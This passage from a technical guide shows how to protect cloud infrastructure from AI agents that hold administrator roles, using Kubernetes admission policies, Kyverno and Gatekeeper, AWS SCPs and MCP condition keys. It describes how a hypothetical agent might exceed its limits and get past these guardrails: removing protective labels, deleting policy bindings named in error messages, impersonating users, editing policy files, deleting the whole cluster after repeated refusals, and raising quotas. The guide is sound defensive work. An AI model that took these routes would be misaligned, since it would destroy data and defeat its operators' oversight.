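    message: "Live customer data. Stop and ask the platform team."
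---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: keep-production-everywhere
spec:
  policyName: keep-production
  validationActions: [Deny]
```

A policy object contains the rule, and a second object, called a binding, puts it into effect. Kubernetes' *Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* explains that a policy does nothing without a binding. A binding can warn about or record a violation instead of refusing the request.

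A request passes if the expression is true. The expression reads the label from `oldObject`, which holds the namespace as it exists now. CEL rules can also read `object`, which holds the new version of whatever the caller is creating or changing, but a deletion has no new version. According to the Kubernetes API reference, `object` is null for DELETE requests, so a rule that looked for the label there would not work.

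The question marks handle a missing label, in which case `orValue` returns an empty string. Without them, a namespace with no `env` label would cause an error and `failurePolicy: Fail` would reject the request, so nobody could delete an ordinary test namespace that lacks the label.

When the agent tries to delete orders-production, the label is "production", so the expression is false and the API server rejects the request. The agent can still delete and rebuild orders-staging. If it tried to delete every namespace at once, the server would check each deletion separately and reject the production ones.

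### Ways around the namespace rule

The agent could first remove the label and then delete the namespace. Editing a label is an UPDATE request, which the policy above does not cover. A second policy for UPDATE can close this gap by comparing the old and new versions:

```
oldObject.metadata.?labels.?env.orValue('') != 'production' ||
object.metadata.?labels.?env.orValue('') == 'production'
```

This allows a change if the namespace wasn't labeled as production before, or if it still is afterward.

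The agent could also delete the objects inside the namespace, such as the one that runs the database or the claim on its disk. Kubernetes delays removing a disk claim only until the program using it stops. The retailer therefore needs another policy that rejects requests to delete these objects in any namespace with the production label. That policy would also apply to Kubernetes' own cleanup after someone deletes a namespace. An engineer who wanted to retire orders-production would have to remove its binding first, or the namespace would remain half deleted.

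Exceptions are harder to write safely. SMS's *Preventing destructive automation in Kubernetes part 2* describes a framework built on ValidatingAdmissionPolicy that allows a change if the caller is on a list of allowed identities. It also recognizes an approval annotation, which is a note attached to an object. Both are reasonable for engineers with limited roles, but an agent with cluster-admin can write the annotation itself. It can also normally impersonate another user, because cluster-admin includes permission to do so, and the admission rule then checks the impersonated identity. CEL rules can check whether the caller holds a particular permission, but this doesn't stop the agent either, because it holds every permission.

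### Gatekeeper and Kyverno

Before Kubernetes had CEL policies, administrators had to use webhooks to enforce custom rules, and many still do. With a webhook, the API server sends each matching request to a separate program and waits for its response. Open Policy Agent (OPA) Gatekeeper and Kyverno are two widely used programs for this. OPA is a general-purpose policy engine with its own language, Rego, and Gatekeeper connects it to Kubernetes. Kyverno's policies look like other Kubernetes objects, so administrators don't have to learn Rego. Nirmata created Kyverno and in 2020 donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts Kubernetes. Kyverno is now a graduated CNCF project, according to the foundation's *Extending Kubernetes policy enforcement to runtime security for AI workloads* (2026).

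Companies already use Kyverno to prevent deletions. The first use case in CNCF's *Policy as code* (2026) protects custom resources, which are object types that a company adds to Kubernetes. Giant Swarm, which runs clusters for customers, installs a Kyverno policy that blocks deletion of objects with a particular label. Giant Swarm's *Prevent accidental deletion of resources* tells customers to check first that the policy covers the type of object they want to protect. The label has no effect on other types, and someone who added it might wrongly believe the object was safe.

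The webhook must also be registered for DELETE requests. Gatekeeper's default installation has traditionally covered only creation and updates, so the retailer should check this setting before relying on Gatekeeper to enforce a deletion rule.

| | ValidatingAdmissionPolicy | Gatekeeper | Kyverno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rule runs | Inside the API server | In a separate program | In a separate program |
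| Main language | CEL | Rego | Kubernetes-style YAML, with CEL in newer policies |
| What a rule can check | The request, the old and new object, and settings supplied to the policy | Also other objects in the cluster and outside data | Also other objects in the cluster and outside data |
| If the separate program stops | Does not apply | failurePolicy decides | failurePolicy decides |

A webhook can do things that a CEL expression cannot. The Kubernetes documentation gives the example of looking up a container image's signature in an outside registry. But a webhook is another program that someone has to run and keep available. *KEP-3488*, the Kubernetes design proposal for CEL policies, lists reducing this infrastructure burden as one motive. The namespace rule needs only the namespace's own label, so the built-in policy is the better choice.

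### When the check itself fails

The failurePolicy setting determines what the API server does when a webhook is unreachable or takes too long to respond. With Fail, the server rejects the request, as the study notes *Admission Controllers and Webhooks* explain. With Ignore, the server continues processing the request as though the webhook did not exist.

Gatekeeper and Kyverno usually run inside the cluster they protect, so an agent with cluster-admin can stop them like any other program. If their webhooks' failurePolicy is Ignore, the API server then accepts requests without their checks, and the agent can delete production resources. The agent might disable the guardrail by accident, for example by shutting down a program it doesn't recognize to free memory for a staging workload.

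The Fail setting prevents this, but while the webhook is down, nobody can make any change that it covers, even an urgent repair to the shop. If the webhook covers changes in its own namespace, it can block its own restart. Administrators therefore often exempt the policy program's namespace and kube-system, where Kubernetes runs its own components.

Such an exemption lets anyone who can work in the exempt namespace avoid the policy. A sample policy in Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* forbids privileged containers, which have wide access to the machine they run on, in every namespace except kube-system. The agent in the example could still start a privileged container there.

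A CEL policy has no separate program to stop, but its expressions can still cause errors. Policies may have match conditions, which decide whether the rule applies to a request at all. OKD's *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy* gives the logic:

| Result of the match conditions | With Fail | With Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is false | Policy skipped | Policy skipped |
| All are true | Policy evaluated | Policy evaluated |
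| At least one causes an error and none is false | Request refused | Policy skipped |

Fail is the safer setting for a rule that protects production data, particularly when the rule covers only deletions, because a mistake in the rule would then block a few deletions and leave the rest of the cluster working.

### Requests that admission does not cover

Admission controllers act on requests to create, change or delete objects, and on some requests to connect to a running program, but not on reads. An agent with the cluster-admin role can therefore read the password for an orders database from a Secret, the Kubernetes object that stores passwords and keys. Admission controllers also can't stop the agent from using that password to log in to the database over the network and drop every table, because that connection doesn't go through the API server.

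The agent could instead ask the API server to open a shell inside the database's container. An admission rule can refuse that connection, but it does not apply to the commands the agent types once the shell is open. RBAC controls reads. A role that leaves out Secrets in orders-production would have kept the agent from reading the password, which is one reason an admission rule can't replace careful permissions.

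### Deleting the policy

An agent with cluster-admin can remove the namespace rule, just as an Owner can remove an Azure lock. Admission policies are objects in the cluster, and Kubernetes (2026) acknowledges in a blog post on version 1.36 that anyone with the right permissions can delete them. The error the agent receives includes the names of the policy and its binding, so the agent can delete the binding and then delete orders-production.

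Kubernetes does not apply policies and webhooks created through the API to the objects that configure admission, because a faulty policy could then block its own repair. As a result, one policy created through the API can't protect another.

Version 1.36 introduced manifest-based admission control to close this gap. Administrators save policies as files on the machine that runs the API server, and the server loads them before it accepts any requests. Nobody can view or change these policies through the Kubernetes API. They still work when etcd is unavailable, and the server evaluates them before ordinary policies. The feature was in alpha and off by default in version 1.36. It moved to beta in version 1.37, which Kubernetes (2026) announced on 26 August. Administrators should check that the feature is on in their cluster before relying on it.

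The retailer could use this feature in two ways. It could move the namespace rule into a file, where the names of the policy and its binding must end in .static.k8s.io. The agent then couldn't delete the binding, because it would not exist in the API. Or the retailer could leave the rule in the API, where it is easier to update, and add a file-based policy that forbids changing or deleting any admission object with a "protected" label. Kubernetes provides a sample policy for this, which checks the label on the existing object so that the agent can't get around it by removing the label first.

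File-based policies have some limits of their own:

- They cannot refer to other objects in the cluster for their settings, and a file-based webhook has to use a fixed web address.
- Each API server loads its own files. Large clusters often have several servers, and if one lacks the file, an agent that keeps retrying may reach that server and succeed. Kubernetes publishes a hash of each server's files so that administrators can detect a mismatch.
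- An invalid file prevents a server from starting. If someone introduces the error while the server is running, it keeps the last valid version.

Kubernetes' design proposal, *KEP-5793*, says that nobody can bypass or modify these policies through the Kubernetes API, but that does not protect the policy files from someone with access to the API server's machine. If the retailer runs its own cluster, an agent with cluster-admin might be able to edit the files by starting a container that can write to the API server's disk. The retailer should therefore add a file-based rule against such containers, with no exemption for kube-system that an agent could use. With a managed service such as Amazon's EKS, the provider runs the API server and customers can't reach its disk, so they can use the feature only if the provider offers a way to supply the files.

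### Deleting the whole cluster

Suppose the retailer's cluster runs on EKS and the agent also has its AWS administrator role. After several refusals, the agent concludes that the cluster is broken and asks AWS to delete it. This eks:DeleteCluster request goes to the AWS control plane, which checks it against AWS policies. The cluster's API server never receives the request, so admission policies can't block it. If AWS allows the request, every admission policy is deleted with the cluster, including those loaded from files.

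Only a rule at the cloud level, such as an SCP that denies eks:DeleteCluster, can stop an agent from deleting the cluster. The agent could also delete the virtual machines that run the containers or the disks that hold their data, so those actions need rules too. Cloud rules in turn depend on admission controllers, because an SCP does not apply to a request to delete a namespace, which goes straight to the cluster's API server.

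| The agent's request | Admission policy in the cluster | SCP in AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the namespace orders-production | Can refuse | Does not apply |
| Delete the admission policy | Can refuse only if loaded from a file | Does not apply |
| Read the database password from a Secret | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Delete the EKS cluster | Does not apply | Can refuse |
| Delete the database's disk through AWS | Does not apply | Can refuse |

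### One setting for both levels

A company that must set these protections separately for each cluster is likely to miss some. CNCF's *One flag, many guardrails* (10 November 2026) is about making a platform "safe enough to delegate". It draws on a talk that Julien Semaan of the software company Kubex and Corey McGalliard of Akamai Cloud gave at KubeCon Europe that year. Their slides, in *GitOps Gone Wild*, set out the design.

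The speakers start from GitOps, in which engineers keep descriptions of their systems in a code repository and software applies every approved change automatically. If an agent puts a wrong value in one file, the software can apply it to every cluster that uses the file, and it will undo an engineer's attempt to fix a cluster by hand.

Their answer is a single setting called "protected" on the object that describes a cluster. Turning it on has effects at both levels:

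- On the cloud side, it turns on the provider's deletion protection, blocks deletion of infrastructure and prevents anyone from changing the cluster's region. It also pauses Crossplane, a tool that creates and changes cloud resources from within Kubernetes, for critical resources.
- Inside the cluster, it enforces Kyverno policies against changing or deleting critical objects and prevents the removal of applications. It also adds finalizers, which are markers that hold up an object's deletion until some program or person clears them.

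For the retailer, this setting would cover both the namespace and the cluster around it, and an engineer would have only one thing to remember. The slides don't include a count of the mistakes it has prevented. The setting is convenient but also risky, because anyone who can turn it off may remove several protections at once. The retailer should not give agents that permission and should require a second person to approve turning it off.

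McGalliard would not yet give an agent the access in this example. In a TFiR interview, *The RBAC Reality Check for AI in Platform Engineering*, he says that narrow permissions and enforced policies have to be in place before agents can safely make changes, just as they should be for an intern or a senior developer. Some companies already let agents write to their clusters, but he prefers read-only access for now, so that his team can use an agent's diagnosis without letting it change anything. Admission controllers don't check reads, so the retailer would need RBAC to stop even a read-only agent from reading the password for orders-db.

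## Writing rules against destructive operations and unapproved regions

Every control described so far depends on someone deciding in advance which requests to forbid. The SCPs for orders-db have mostly named one action, DeleteDBInstance, but an agent can destroy the same data with many other requests.

### Four kinds of destructive operation

| Kind | Example for orders-db | What a rule has to deny |
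|---|---|---|
| Named deletion | Delete the database or one of its snapshots | Actions whose names begin with Delete |
| Change that destroys by effect | Set backup retention to zero days | A general action such as ModifyDBInstance |
| Removal of protection | Schedule deletion of the encryption key, or turn off logging | Actions in several other services |
| Data-plane deletion | Log in and drop every table | AWS policies cannot deny the command |

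The easiest destructive actions to find are those whose names begin with Delete, and AWS lists 26 of them for RDS. A rule that blocks only DeleteDBInstance stops the agent from deleting the orders-db database, but not its snapshots (saved copies) or automated backups.

A destructive change is harder to spot when the action that makes it also does routine work. For example, engineers use ModifyDBInstance both to add storage and to set how long RDS keeps automated backups. According to AWS's *Backup retention period*, this setting can be 0 to 35 days, and 0 turns automated backups off. AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* adds that turning them off deletes all the existing ones, and mentions a large data load as a reason to do so temporarily. An agent that turned them off during a repair would erase the backup history, and turning them on again would not restore it.

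S3 lifecycle rules can delete files once they reach a certain age, so an agent that sets the age to one day can empty a bucket without sending a deletion request. CloudFormation can also replace a database when certain properties in its template change, creating a new one and deleting the old one. A rule against deletion still helps in that case, because CloudFormation has to send RDS a deletion request.

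Removing a protection may not cause damage immediately. If the agent schedules deletion of the key that encrypts orders-db, AWS destroys the key 7 to 30 days later, and nobody can then read the database or its encrypted backups. AWS's *Identity Guide* recommends SCPs that block deleting keys and turning off security services such as GuardDuty, which detects threats. Some action names in the guide's sample code contain stray spaces, so administrators should check each name before copying it.

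AWS's *Data Destruction*, an entry in a catalog of attack techniques, describes how attackers combine several of these operations: they turn off deletion protection, set backup retention to zero, delete the backups, and then delete the database, typically as part of a ransomware campaign. An agent cleaning up an environment it believes is abandoned could send the same requests.

### SQL commands and the data-plane gap

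An SCP does not apply to a DROP command, but it can sometimes control who logs in. When someone logs in to RDS with IAM credentials instead of a database password, the login requires the rds-db:connect action. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Amazon RDS IAM Authentication IAM Actions* lists this as the only action for RDS IAM authentication, so a policy can deny the login but not a particular command.

Aurora is a partial exception because programs can send SQL to an Aurora cluster as AWS requests through the RDS Data API. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon RDS Data API* lists the API's own IAM actions, so an SCP can block SQL sent this way. But the permission covers SQL statements in general, so a rule that blocks DROP also blocks ordinary queries.

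Control-plane rules can still make a data-plane deletion less likely. An agent that is allowed to call ModifyDBInstance on orders-db can reset the master password, log in and drop every table. Denying ModifyDBInstance prevents that reset, and denying access to the production password in Secrets Manager keeps the agent from reading it there. If the agent already has a password, the remaining protection is in the database itself, where an administrator can give the agent a user without permission to drop tables.

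Control-plane rules also protect backups. If the agent drops every table in orders-db, the retailer can restore the database to a point before the command, as long as the rules kept the agent from deleting the backups first.

### Deny lists and allow lists

The two ways of using SCPs described earlier are called deny lists and allow lists. A deny list keeps the FullAWSAccess policy and adds Deny statements. An allow list, also called deny by default, replaces FullAWSAccess with a list of permitted services.

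The choice between a deny list and an allow list matters most when AWS launches a new service. A deny list lets an agent with an administrator role use the service on the day it launches, while an allow list blocks the agent's requests to the service until an administrator adds it to the list.

The difference matters less for orders-db than for anything the retailer later stores in a new service. A new service that manages databases would normally still have to call RDS to delete orders-db, using the agent's identity or a role in the shop account, and the existing Deny would apply. No existing Deny statement covers what is stored in the new service itself.

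An allow list of services also does not block new actions in a service already on it. AWS warns that wildcards match actions it adds later, so `rds:*` in an Allow statement can permit a destructive action that nobody at the company has reviewed. The same behavior is useful in a Deny statement, because `rds:Delete*` will cover future deletion actions if AWS starts their names with `Delete`.

A Deny statement with NotAction gives much the same result as an allow list:

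```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "NotAction": ["rds:*", "ec2:*", "s3:*", "cloudwatch:*", "iam:*", "sts:*"],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

This statement denies every action outside six services, so it also blocks any services AWS adds later. FullAWSAccess can stay attached. However, it is easy to leave a necessary service off the list. This one omits KMS, the encryption-key service, so an attempt to create an encrypted database could fail.

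| Event | Deny list | Allow list of services | Deny with NotAction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS launches a new service | Agent can use it at once | Blocked until an administrator adds it | Blocked until an administrator adds it |
| AWS adds an action to a permitted service | Permitted, unless a Deny matches it | Permitted, if the list uses a wildcard | Permitted, if the list uses a wildcard |
| An administrator forgets something | The agent can do it | Legitimate work fails | Legitimate work fails |
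| Someone attaches a broad Allow at the same level | No effect | Cancels the list | No effect |

The third row is the best argument for an allow list. When an allow list is missing something, somebody complains, but a gap in a deny list can go unnoticed until an agent finds it. But AWS points out that deny lists need less maintenance. Switching an existing organization to an allow list is also risky, because the change takes effect immediately and the list has to include every service already in use. AWS suggests checking IAM's record of when each service was last used.

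For an account as busy as shop, a deny list is more practical. It can also block deletions in an emergency. AWS's guide suggests doing this temporarily while a team responds to an incident, and an administrator could do the same when an agent starts deleting resources.

### Building a rule for production databases

Suppose the retailer has tagged orders-db with env: production and the staging copy with env: staging. It keeps FullAWSAccess and attaches a new SCP to the shop account. The first version denies deletion and modification throughout RDS:

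```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["rds:Delete*", "rds:ModifyDBInstance"],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The statement denies ModifyDBInstance entirely because AWS's conditions for backup retention and deletion protection cover only groups of database clusters. AWS also lists no condition that would allow a deletion only if the caller takes a final snapshot.

This version protects orders-db, but it also stops the agent from rebuilding the staging copy, and engineers can't delete even an unused group of settings. The second version therefore adds a condition to the statement:

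```
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceTag/env": "production" }
}
```

The Deny now applies only to resources with the production tag. AWS lists this condition for all 26 deletion actions. The rule protects a new production database as soon as someone tags it, and renaming the database does not remove that protection.

Protection now depends on correct tags. The comparison is case-sensitive, so a database tagged "Production" has no protection. Snapshots and automated backups have their own tags, so the agent can delete a snapshot of orders-db that lacks the production tag. Conversely, if an engineer creates the staging copy from a production snapshot, the copy may inherit the production tag, and the agent then can't rebuild it.

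As in Google Cloud, the retailer could reverse the condition and deny changes to anything not tagged "staging". This also protects untagged resources, because IAM treats a missing tag as not equal to "staging". However, engineers then have to tag everything they may later want to delete.

The retailer could also block the creation of databases without an env tag. AWS's *Example SCPs for tagging resources* has a similar rule for stored secrets, with a warning that it prevents CloudFormation from creating them. CloudFormation tags a secret only after creating it, so the rule rejects the creation request. The retailer should therefore test such a rule with every tool that creates its databases.

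### Services that ignore tags

Some AWS services do not support tags in access decisions. AWS publishes a table that marks a service "Yes" if it supports the three standard tag conditions for all its resource types, and "Partial" if it supports them for only some. RDS, DynamoDB and KMS have full support. S3, Lambda and the queue service SQS have partial support, and the DNS service Route 53 has none.

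If the retailer extended its production rule to Route 53, the condition would never be true, and the agent could delete the records that lead customers to the shop. The reversed rule would also fail, because it would block every deletion in Route 53. For a service like this, the policy has to identify resources by ARN instead.

Tag conditions can also behave differently across services. In *SCP to deny tag deletion not working for SQS*, a thread on AWS's support forum, a customer describes an SCP that blocked tag removal for virtual machines but not for queues. According to the accepted answer, AWS does not evaluate policies in one central place. The retailer should therefore test the rule on each service it is meant to cover.

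### Protecting the tag

As in Google Cloud and Azure, the agent could get around the rule by changing the tag. AWS's *Specifying conditions* recommends restricting who can change tags when a company uses them to control access. Its sample policy denies adding or removing any tag on any RDS resource.

As an SCP, that sample would cause trouble. To create a database with tags, a caller also needs permission to add tags, according to AWS's *Grant permission to tag Amazon RDS resources during creation*, so the rule would prevent everyone in the account from creating a tagged database. AWS may check the same permission when someone deletes a database, probably because the final snapshot can inherit its tags. The retailer can write a narrower statement:

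```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["rds:AddTagsToResource", "rds:RemoveTagsFromResource"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceTag/env": "production" },
    "ForAnyValue:StringEquals": { "aws:TagKeys": "env" }
  }
}
```

The Deny applies only when the resource already has the production tag and the request involves the env tag. The agent can still change other tags on orders-db, such as the cost center tag, and it can tag the staging copy freely. The retailer should check that it can still create a tagged production database.

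An AWS blog post describes a more elaborate design in which principals have tags as well. It requires that only an IAM administrator can change a resource's authorization tag once it is set, and that only a principal with a matching tag can change the resource's other tags. This suits companies with many teams, but they must also protect the tags on principals, because an agent with an administrator role could tag its own role to match unless another rule prevents it. AWS says its sample SCP is incomplete and should not be used in production as it stands.

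### Exempting the deployment role

Someone still has to maintain orders-db. The retailer's deployment pipeline, the software that applies approved changes, uses a role called orders-deploy. The retailer exempts it with the same kind of condition it used for database-admin, added to both statements:

```
"ArnNotLike": {
  "aws:PrincipalARN": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/orders-deploy"
}
```

The pipeline can now resize or retire orders-db, but so can anyone who gets control of the role. Its trust policy, which lists who may assume it, names only the pipeline. An administrator could normally rewrite that list, so the SCP needs another statement:

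```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy", "iam:DeleteRole", "iam:PassRole"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/orders-deploy"
}
```

Denying DeleteRole prevents the agent from deleting the role and creating a new one with the same name. AWS's *General examples* (2025) includes a sample that denies ten actions on a protected role, including the first two but not PassRole. That omission matters when the role is exempt from an SCP, because the agent could use the role through a service such as Lambda if the trust policy also named that service.

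The statement also applies to the retailer's own administrators in the shop account. Another AWS sample exempts an administrator role from this type of rule, but that role then needs the same protection.

AWS's samples exempt roles by name, with an asterisk in place of the account number so that the exemption applies in every account. If an account has no role with that name, an agent with an administrator role there could create one and exempt itself. The retailer avoids this by specifying the account number.

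An agent that can approve its own changes can delete orders-db through the pipeline. The same risk applies to pipelines that companies exclude from Azure's deny settings.

### Protecting keys and logs

Rules against removing protection should not depend on the env tag, because logs are useful in staging as well. The retailer puts them in a separate statement:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
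    "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion",
    "kms:DisableKey",
    "cloudtrail:StopLogging",
    "guardduty:DeleteDetector",
    "config:StopConfigurationRecorder"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The last action would stop AWS Config, which records changes to resources. The list is a starting point, since many services have more than one way to turn off a protection. For example, an agent could leave CloudTrail running but delete its log files.

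### Keeping requests to approved regions

An agent with an administrator role can also create resources in any region the account has enabled. It might do this because its usual region has run out of the type of machine it needs, or because a script contains the wrong default region. The company then pays for machines that its engineers may not be watching, and customer data may leave the countries where the company has promised to keep it.

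The condition aws:RequestedRegion checks the region to which a request goes. This statement keeps the shop account to Frankfurt and Ireland:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "NotAction": [
    "iam:*", "organizations:*", "route53:*", "cloudfront:*",
    "sts:*", "support:*", "kms:*", "acm:*"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "aws:RequestedRegion": ["eu-central-1", "eu-west-1"]
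    }
  }
}
```

The services under NotAction are exempt. Most of them are global, which means customers don't choose a region for them. AWS explains that their endpoints are in us-east-1, in Virginia. Without the exemption, a request to create an IAM role would count as a request to Virginia, and nobody in the account could create or change roles.

The list above is shortened from AWS's sample, which has 42 entries. AWS warns that even the full sample may not include its latest global services, and suggests using IAM's record of recently used services to see which ones a company needs.

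Three services on the list are less obvious:

- KMS and AWS Certificate Manager, which supplies website certificates, both work region by region. CloudFront, which delivers web pages from servers near the customer, typically needs its keys and certificates in Virginia, so companies that use CloudFront have to exempt them.
- The Security Token Service is global by default. A company that switches to its regional endpoints can remove it from the list.

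An exemption applies in every region, not only in Virginia. If `kms:*` is on the exemption list, the agent can create encryption keys in Sydney. A company that doesn't use CloudFront should leave KMS and Certificate Manager off the list.

Another AWS sample has a region rule with no exemptions. It works for services hosted in Virginia, such as IAM, because us-east-1 is one of its three approved regions. A European company that copied the rule and replaced those regions with European ones would lose access to IAM.

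Companies that use Control Tower, AWS's tool for setting up and governing many accounts, can turn on a ready-made region rule instead of writing one. AWS offers one version for the whole environment that Control Tower manages and another for a single OU.

A region rule checks where a request is sent, but the request can still have effects in other regions. For example, an agent can send a request to S3 in Frankfurt to set up replication, which copies a bucket's files to a bucket in another region. The rule allows the request because it was sent to Frankfurt. To prevent this, the retailer has to deny the action that sets up replication.

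The rule also blocks requests about existing resources in other regions. Without an exemption, an engineer can't view or shut down a forgotten server in Oregon, so the retailer should look for such resources before attaching the SCP.

### Limiting the size and number of new resources

Even in an approved region, an agent could create a very large database when a small one would do. RDS has a condition called rds:DatabaseClass that checks the type of machine, and AWS uses it in a sample policy for database creation. The retailer can permit only two modest types:

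```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "rds:CreateDBInstance",
    "rds:RestoreDBInstanceFromDBSnapshot"
  ],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:rds:*:*:db:*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "rds:DatabaseClass": ["db.t4g.medium", "db.m7g.large"]
    }
  }
}
```

The rule includes the second action because restoring a snapshot also creates a database. Other actions do too, such as creating a read replica (a copy that handles queries), so a complete rule would include them.

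If the Resource line were an asterisk, the statement could deny every new database, whatever its size. When someone creates a database, AWS also checks permissions on related resources, such as the database's network settings. These have no machine type, and IAM treats a missing value as not equal to the permitted ones.

The agent could also create a small database and enlarge it later with ModifyDBInstance. AWS lists the same condition for that action, but its description does not make clear whether the condition checks the old type or the new one. The retailer should test this on a staging database. For virtual machines, the equivalent condition is ec2:InstanceType.

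These rules limit the size of each resource, but not how many the agent can create. AWS checks each request against an SCP separately, without counting earlier ones, so an agent stuck in a loop could create hundreds of small databases. Service quotas, which AWS sets for each account, usually per region, limit the total regardless of the requester's permissions.

Because most quotas are regional, the region rule makes them tighter. Suppose the quota is 40 databases per region:

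```
most databases = quota per region × regions the agent can use
17 regions:  40 × 17 = 680
2 regions:   40 × 2  = 80
```

Default quotas limit an agent only loosely, because AWS chooses them for its customers in general. The default of 80 databases is far more than a staging repair needs. An agent with an administrator role can also ask AWS to raise a quota, so the retailer should deny servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease. Everyone in an account shares its quotas, so if the agent uses up the quota for virtual machines, the shop may be unable to add servers during a busy sale.

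### How the finished policy treats ten requests

In this table, the agent has its administrator role in the shop account, and the SCP contains all the statements above, with the condition for production tags.

| The agent's request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete orders-db | Refused | It has the production tag |
| Delete the staging copy | Allowed | Its tag is "staging" |
| Change the env tag on orders-db to "staging" | Refused | The SCP protects the tag |
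| Set backup retention for orders-db to zero | Refused | The SCP denies ModifyDBInstance on production databases |
| Delete a snapshot of orders-db that has no env tag | Allowed | The rule depends on the snapshot's own tag |
| Schedule deletion of the key that encrypts orders-db | Refused | The SCP denies this for every key |
| Pass orders-deploy to a Lambda program | Refused | The SCP denies passing that role |
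| Create a small database in Sydney | Refused | Sydney is not an approved region |
| Create a db.r7g.16xlarge database in Frankfurt | Refused | The machine type is not on the list |
| Log in to orders-db with a password and drop every table | SCP does not apply | The command goes to the database software |

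## Applying stricter rules to requests made by agents

The finished policy for the shop account exempts only orders-deploy. Suppose the retailer also wants to let its on-call engineers repair or retire orders-db by hand, so it exempts their administrator role, on-call-admin. One of them then starts a coding agent under that role to fix the staging copy. When the agent asks to delete orders-db, AWS deletes the database because the request comes from an exempt role.

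The agent uses the engineer's credential, so the retailer can apply stricter rules to the agent's requests only if something else in them identifies them as coming from an agent.

How far the retailer can trust such a marker depends on who sets it. Forgery matters most when a policy grants access because of the marker. If a policy denies access because of it, a false marker would only restrict the caller further, but an agent's request with no marker would avoid the denial.

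### Markers from AWS-managed MCP servers

In late 2025, AWS previewed four MCP servers that it hosts. The most general, AWS MCP Server, lets agents call more than 15,000 AWS APIs. It became generally available on 6 May 2026, according to mcp.directory's *AWS MCP Server Setup Guide* (2026).

These servers add two condition keys to the requests they pass on, as AWS explained in March 2026 in *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers*. The first, aws:ViaAWSMCPService, is true if the request came through any of these servers. The second, aws:CalledViaAWSMCP, holds the name of the server, such as eks-mcp.amazonaws.com. The retailer can use the first key in a new SCP statement that doesn't exempt on-call-admin:

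```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["rds:Delete*", "rds:ModifyDBInstance"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceTag/env": "production" },
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  }
}
```

The Deny applies only if both conditions are true. If the agent uses AWS MCP Server to delete orders-db, the request goes through these steps:

1. The server verifies the engineer's credential, which the agent is using.
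2. It adds the two keys and forwards the request to RDS under the engineer's identity.
3. AWS checks the request against the usual policies, finds the Deny and refuses.

If the engineer deletes orders-db from the AWS console, the new statement doesn't apply and the deletion succeeds. The key identifies the route a request took but not who decided to send it, so the statement also blocks an engineer who deliberately tells the agent to delete orders-db through the server. That engineer has to delete it by hand.

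According to AWS, callers cannot forge these keys because AWS adds them within its own service. That makes them more reliable than aws:UserAgent, which also seems to identify the program behind a request. *AWS global condition context keys* warns that callers can set the user agent to anything.

The same reference describes aws:ViaAWSMCPService as false for direct requests, but also says that the key is present only when an MCP server makes the request. Administrators should avoid conditions that test for "false", because these might not work if the key is absent from direct requests. Testing for "true" works in either case.

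Companies that restricted AWS MCP Server early on should check their old policies, because rules meant to block agents may no longer work. AWS used to have separate permissions for the server, such as aws-mcp:InvokeMcp. AWS's *Troubleshooting AWS MCP Server identity and access* explains that these no longer have any effect, even in a Deny statement.

The markers also help investigators, because CloudTrail records the MCP server's name with each request the server forwards. However, AWS classifies these requests as data events, and a company has to turn on logging for those separately. A company that logs only management events could miss the agent's attempt to delete orders-db.

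### A Deny that also blocked people

The March post includes a sample policy for EKS, Amazon's Kubernetes service. It is meant to let agents manage clusters through the EKS MCP server but not through the general one. One statement allows every EKS action if the request came through the EKS server. The other, labeled DenyEKSOperationsViaOtherMCP, denies every EKS action under this condition:

```
"Condition": {
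  "StringNotEquals": {
    "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP": "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

The Deny also applies to an engineer who calls EKS directly, although the label suggests that it should stop only requests through other MCP servers. The engineer's request doesn't include this key, and when a key is missing, AWS treats an ordinary match such as StringEquals as false and a negated match such as StringNotEquals as true.

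In its later post about agents, AWS published the same policy with a second condition:

```
"Condition": {
  "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" },
  "StringNotEquals": {
    "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP": "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

The Deny now requires that the request came through some AWS-managed MCP server and that the server was not the one for EKS. This changes the result for one of three requests:

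| Request to EKS | Value of aws:CalledViaAWSMCP | March version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, through the EKS MCP server | eks-mcp.amazonaws.com | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agent, through AWS MCP Server | aws-mcp.amazonaws.com | Explicit deny | Explicit deny |
| Engineer, directly | Missing | Explicit deny | No explicit deny, but another policy has to allow it |

The last cell matters because the sample's only Allow statement also requires the EKS server, so an engineer whose role has no other policy would still get an implicit deny. If the same role also has AdministratorAccess, the engineer's request succeeds under the later version but fails under the March version.

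The March version of the Deny would be worse in an SCP because it would block direct EKS requests from every engineer and deployment pipeline in the accounts it covers, and no policy inside those accounts could restore access.

Adding AWS's IfExists suffix, which is meant for keys that may be missing, would still leave the engineer blocked, because StringNotEqualsIfExists is also true when the key is absent. The retailer's reversed tag rule, which denies changes to anything not tagged "staging", relies on the same behavior to protect untagged databases. Anyone who writes a negated condition should therefore check what happens to a request that lacks the key.

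### Session tags from self-managed servers

Many companies run MCP servers themselves, either their own or ones they download from AWS. These don't add the two keys. Instead, a company can change the server's code so that it assumes a role for each session and attaches session tags, which are labels that last as long as the session. AWS uses the tag AccessType with the value AI in its example. Policies can then test for it:

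```
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": { "aws:PrincipalTag/AccessType": "AI" }
}
```

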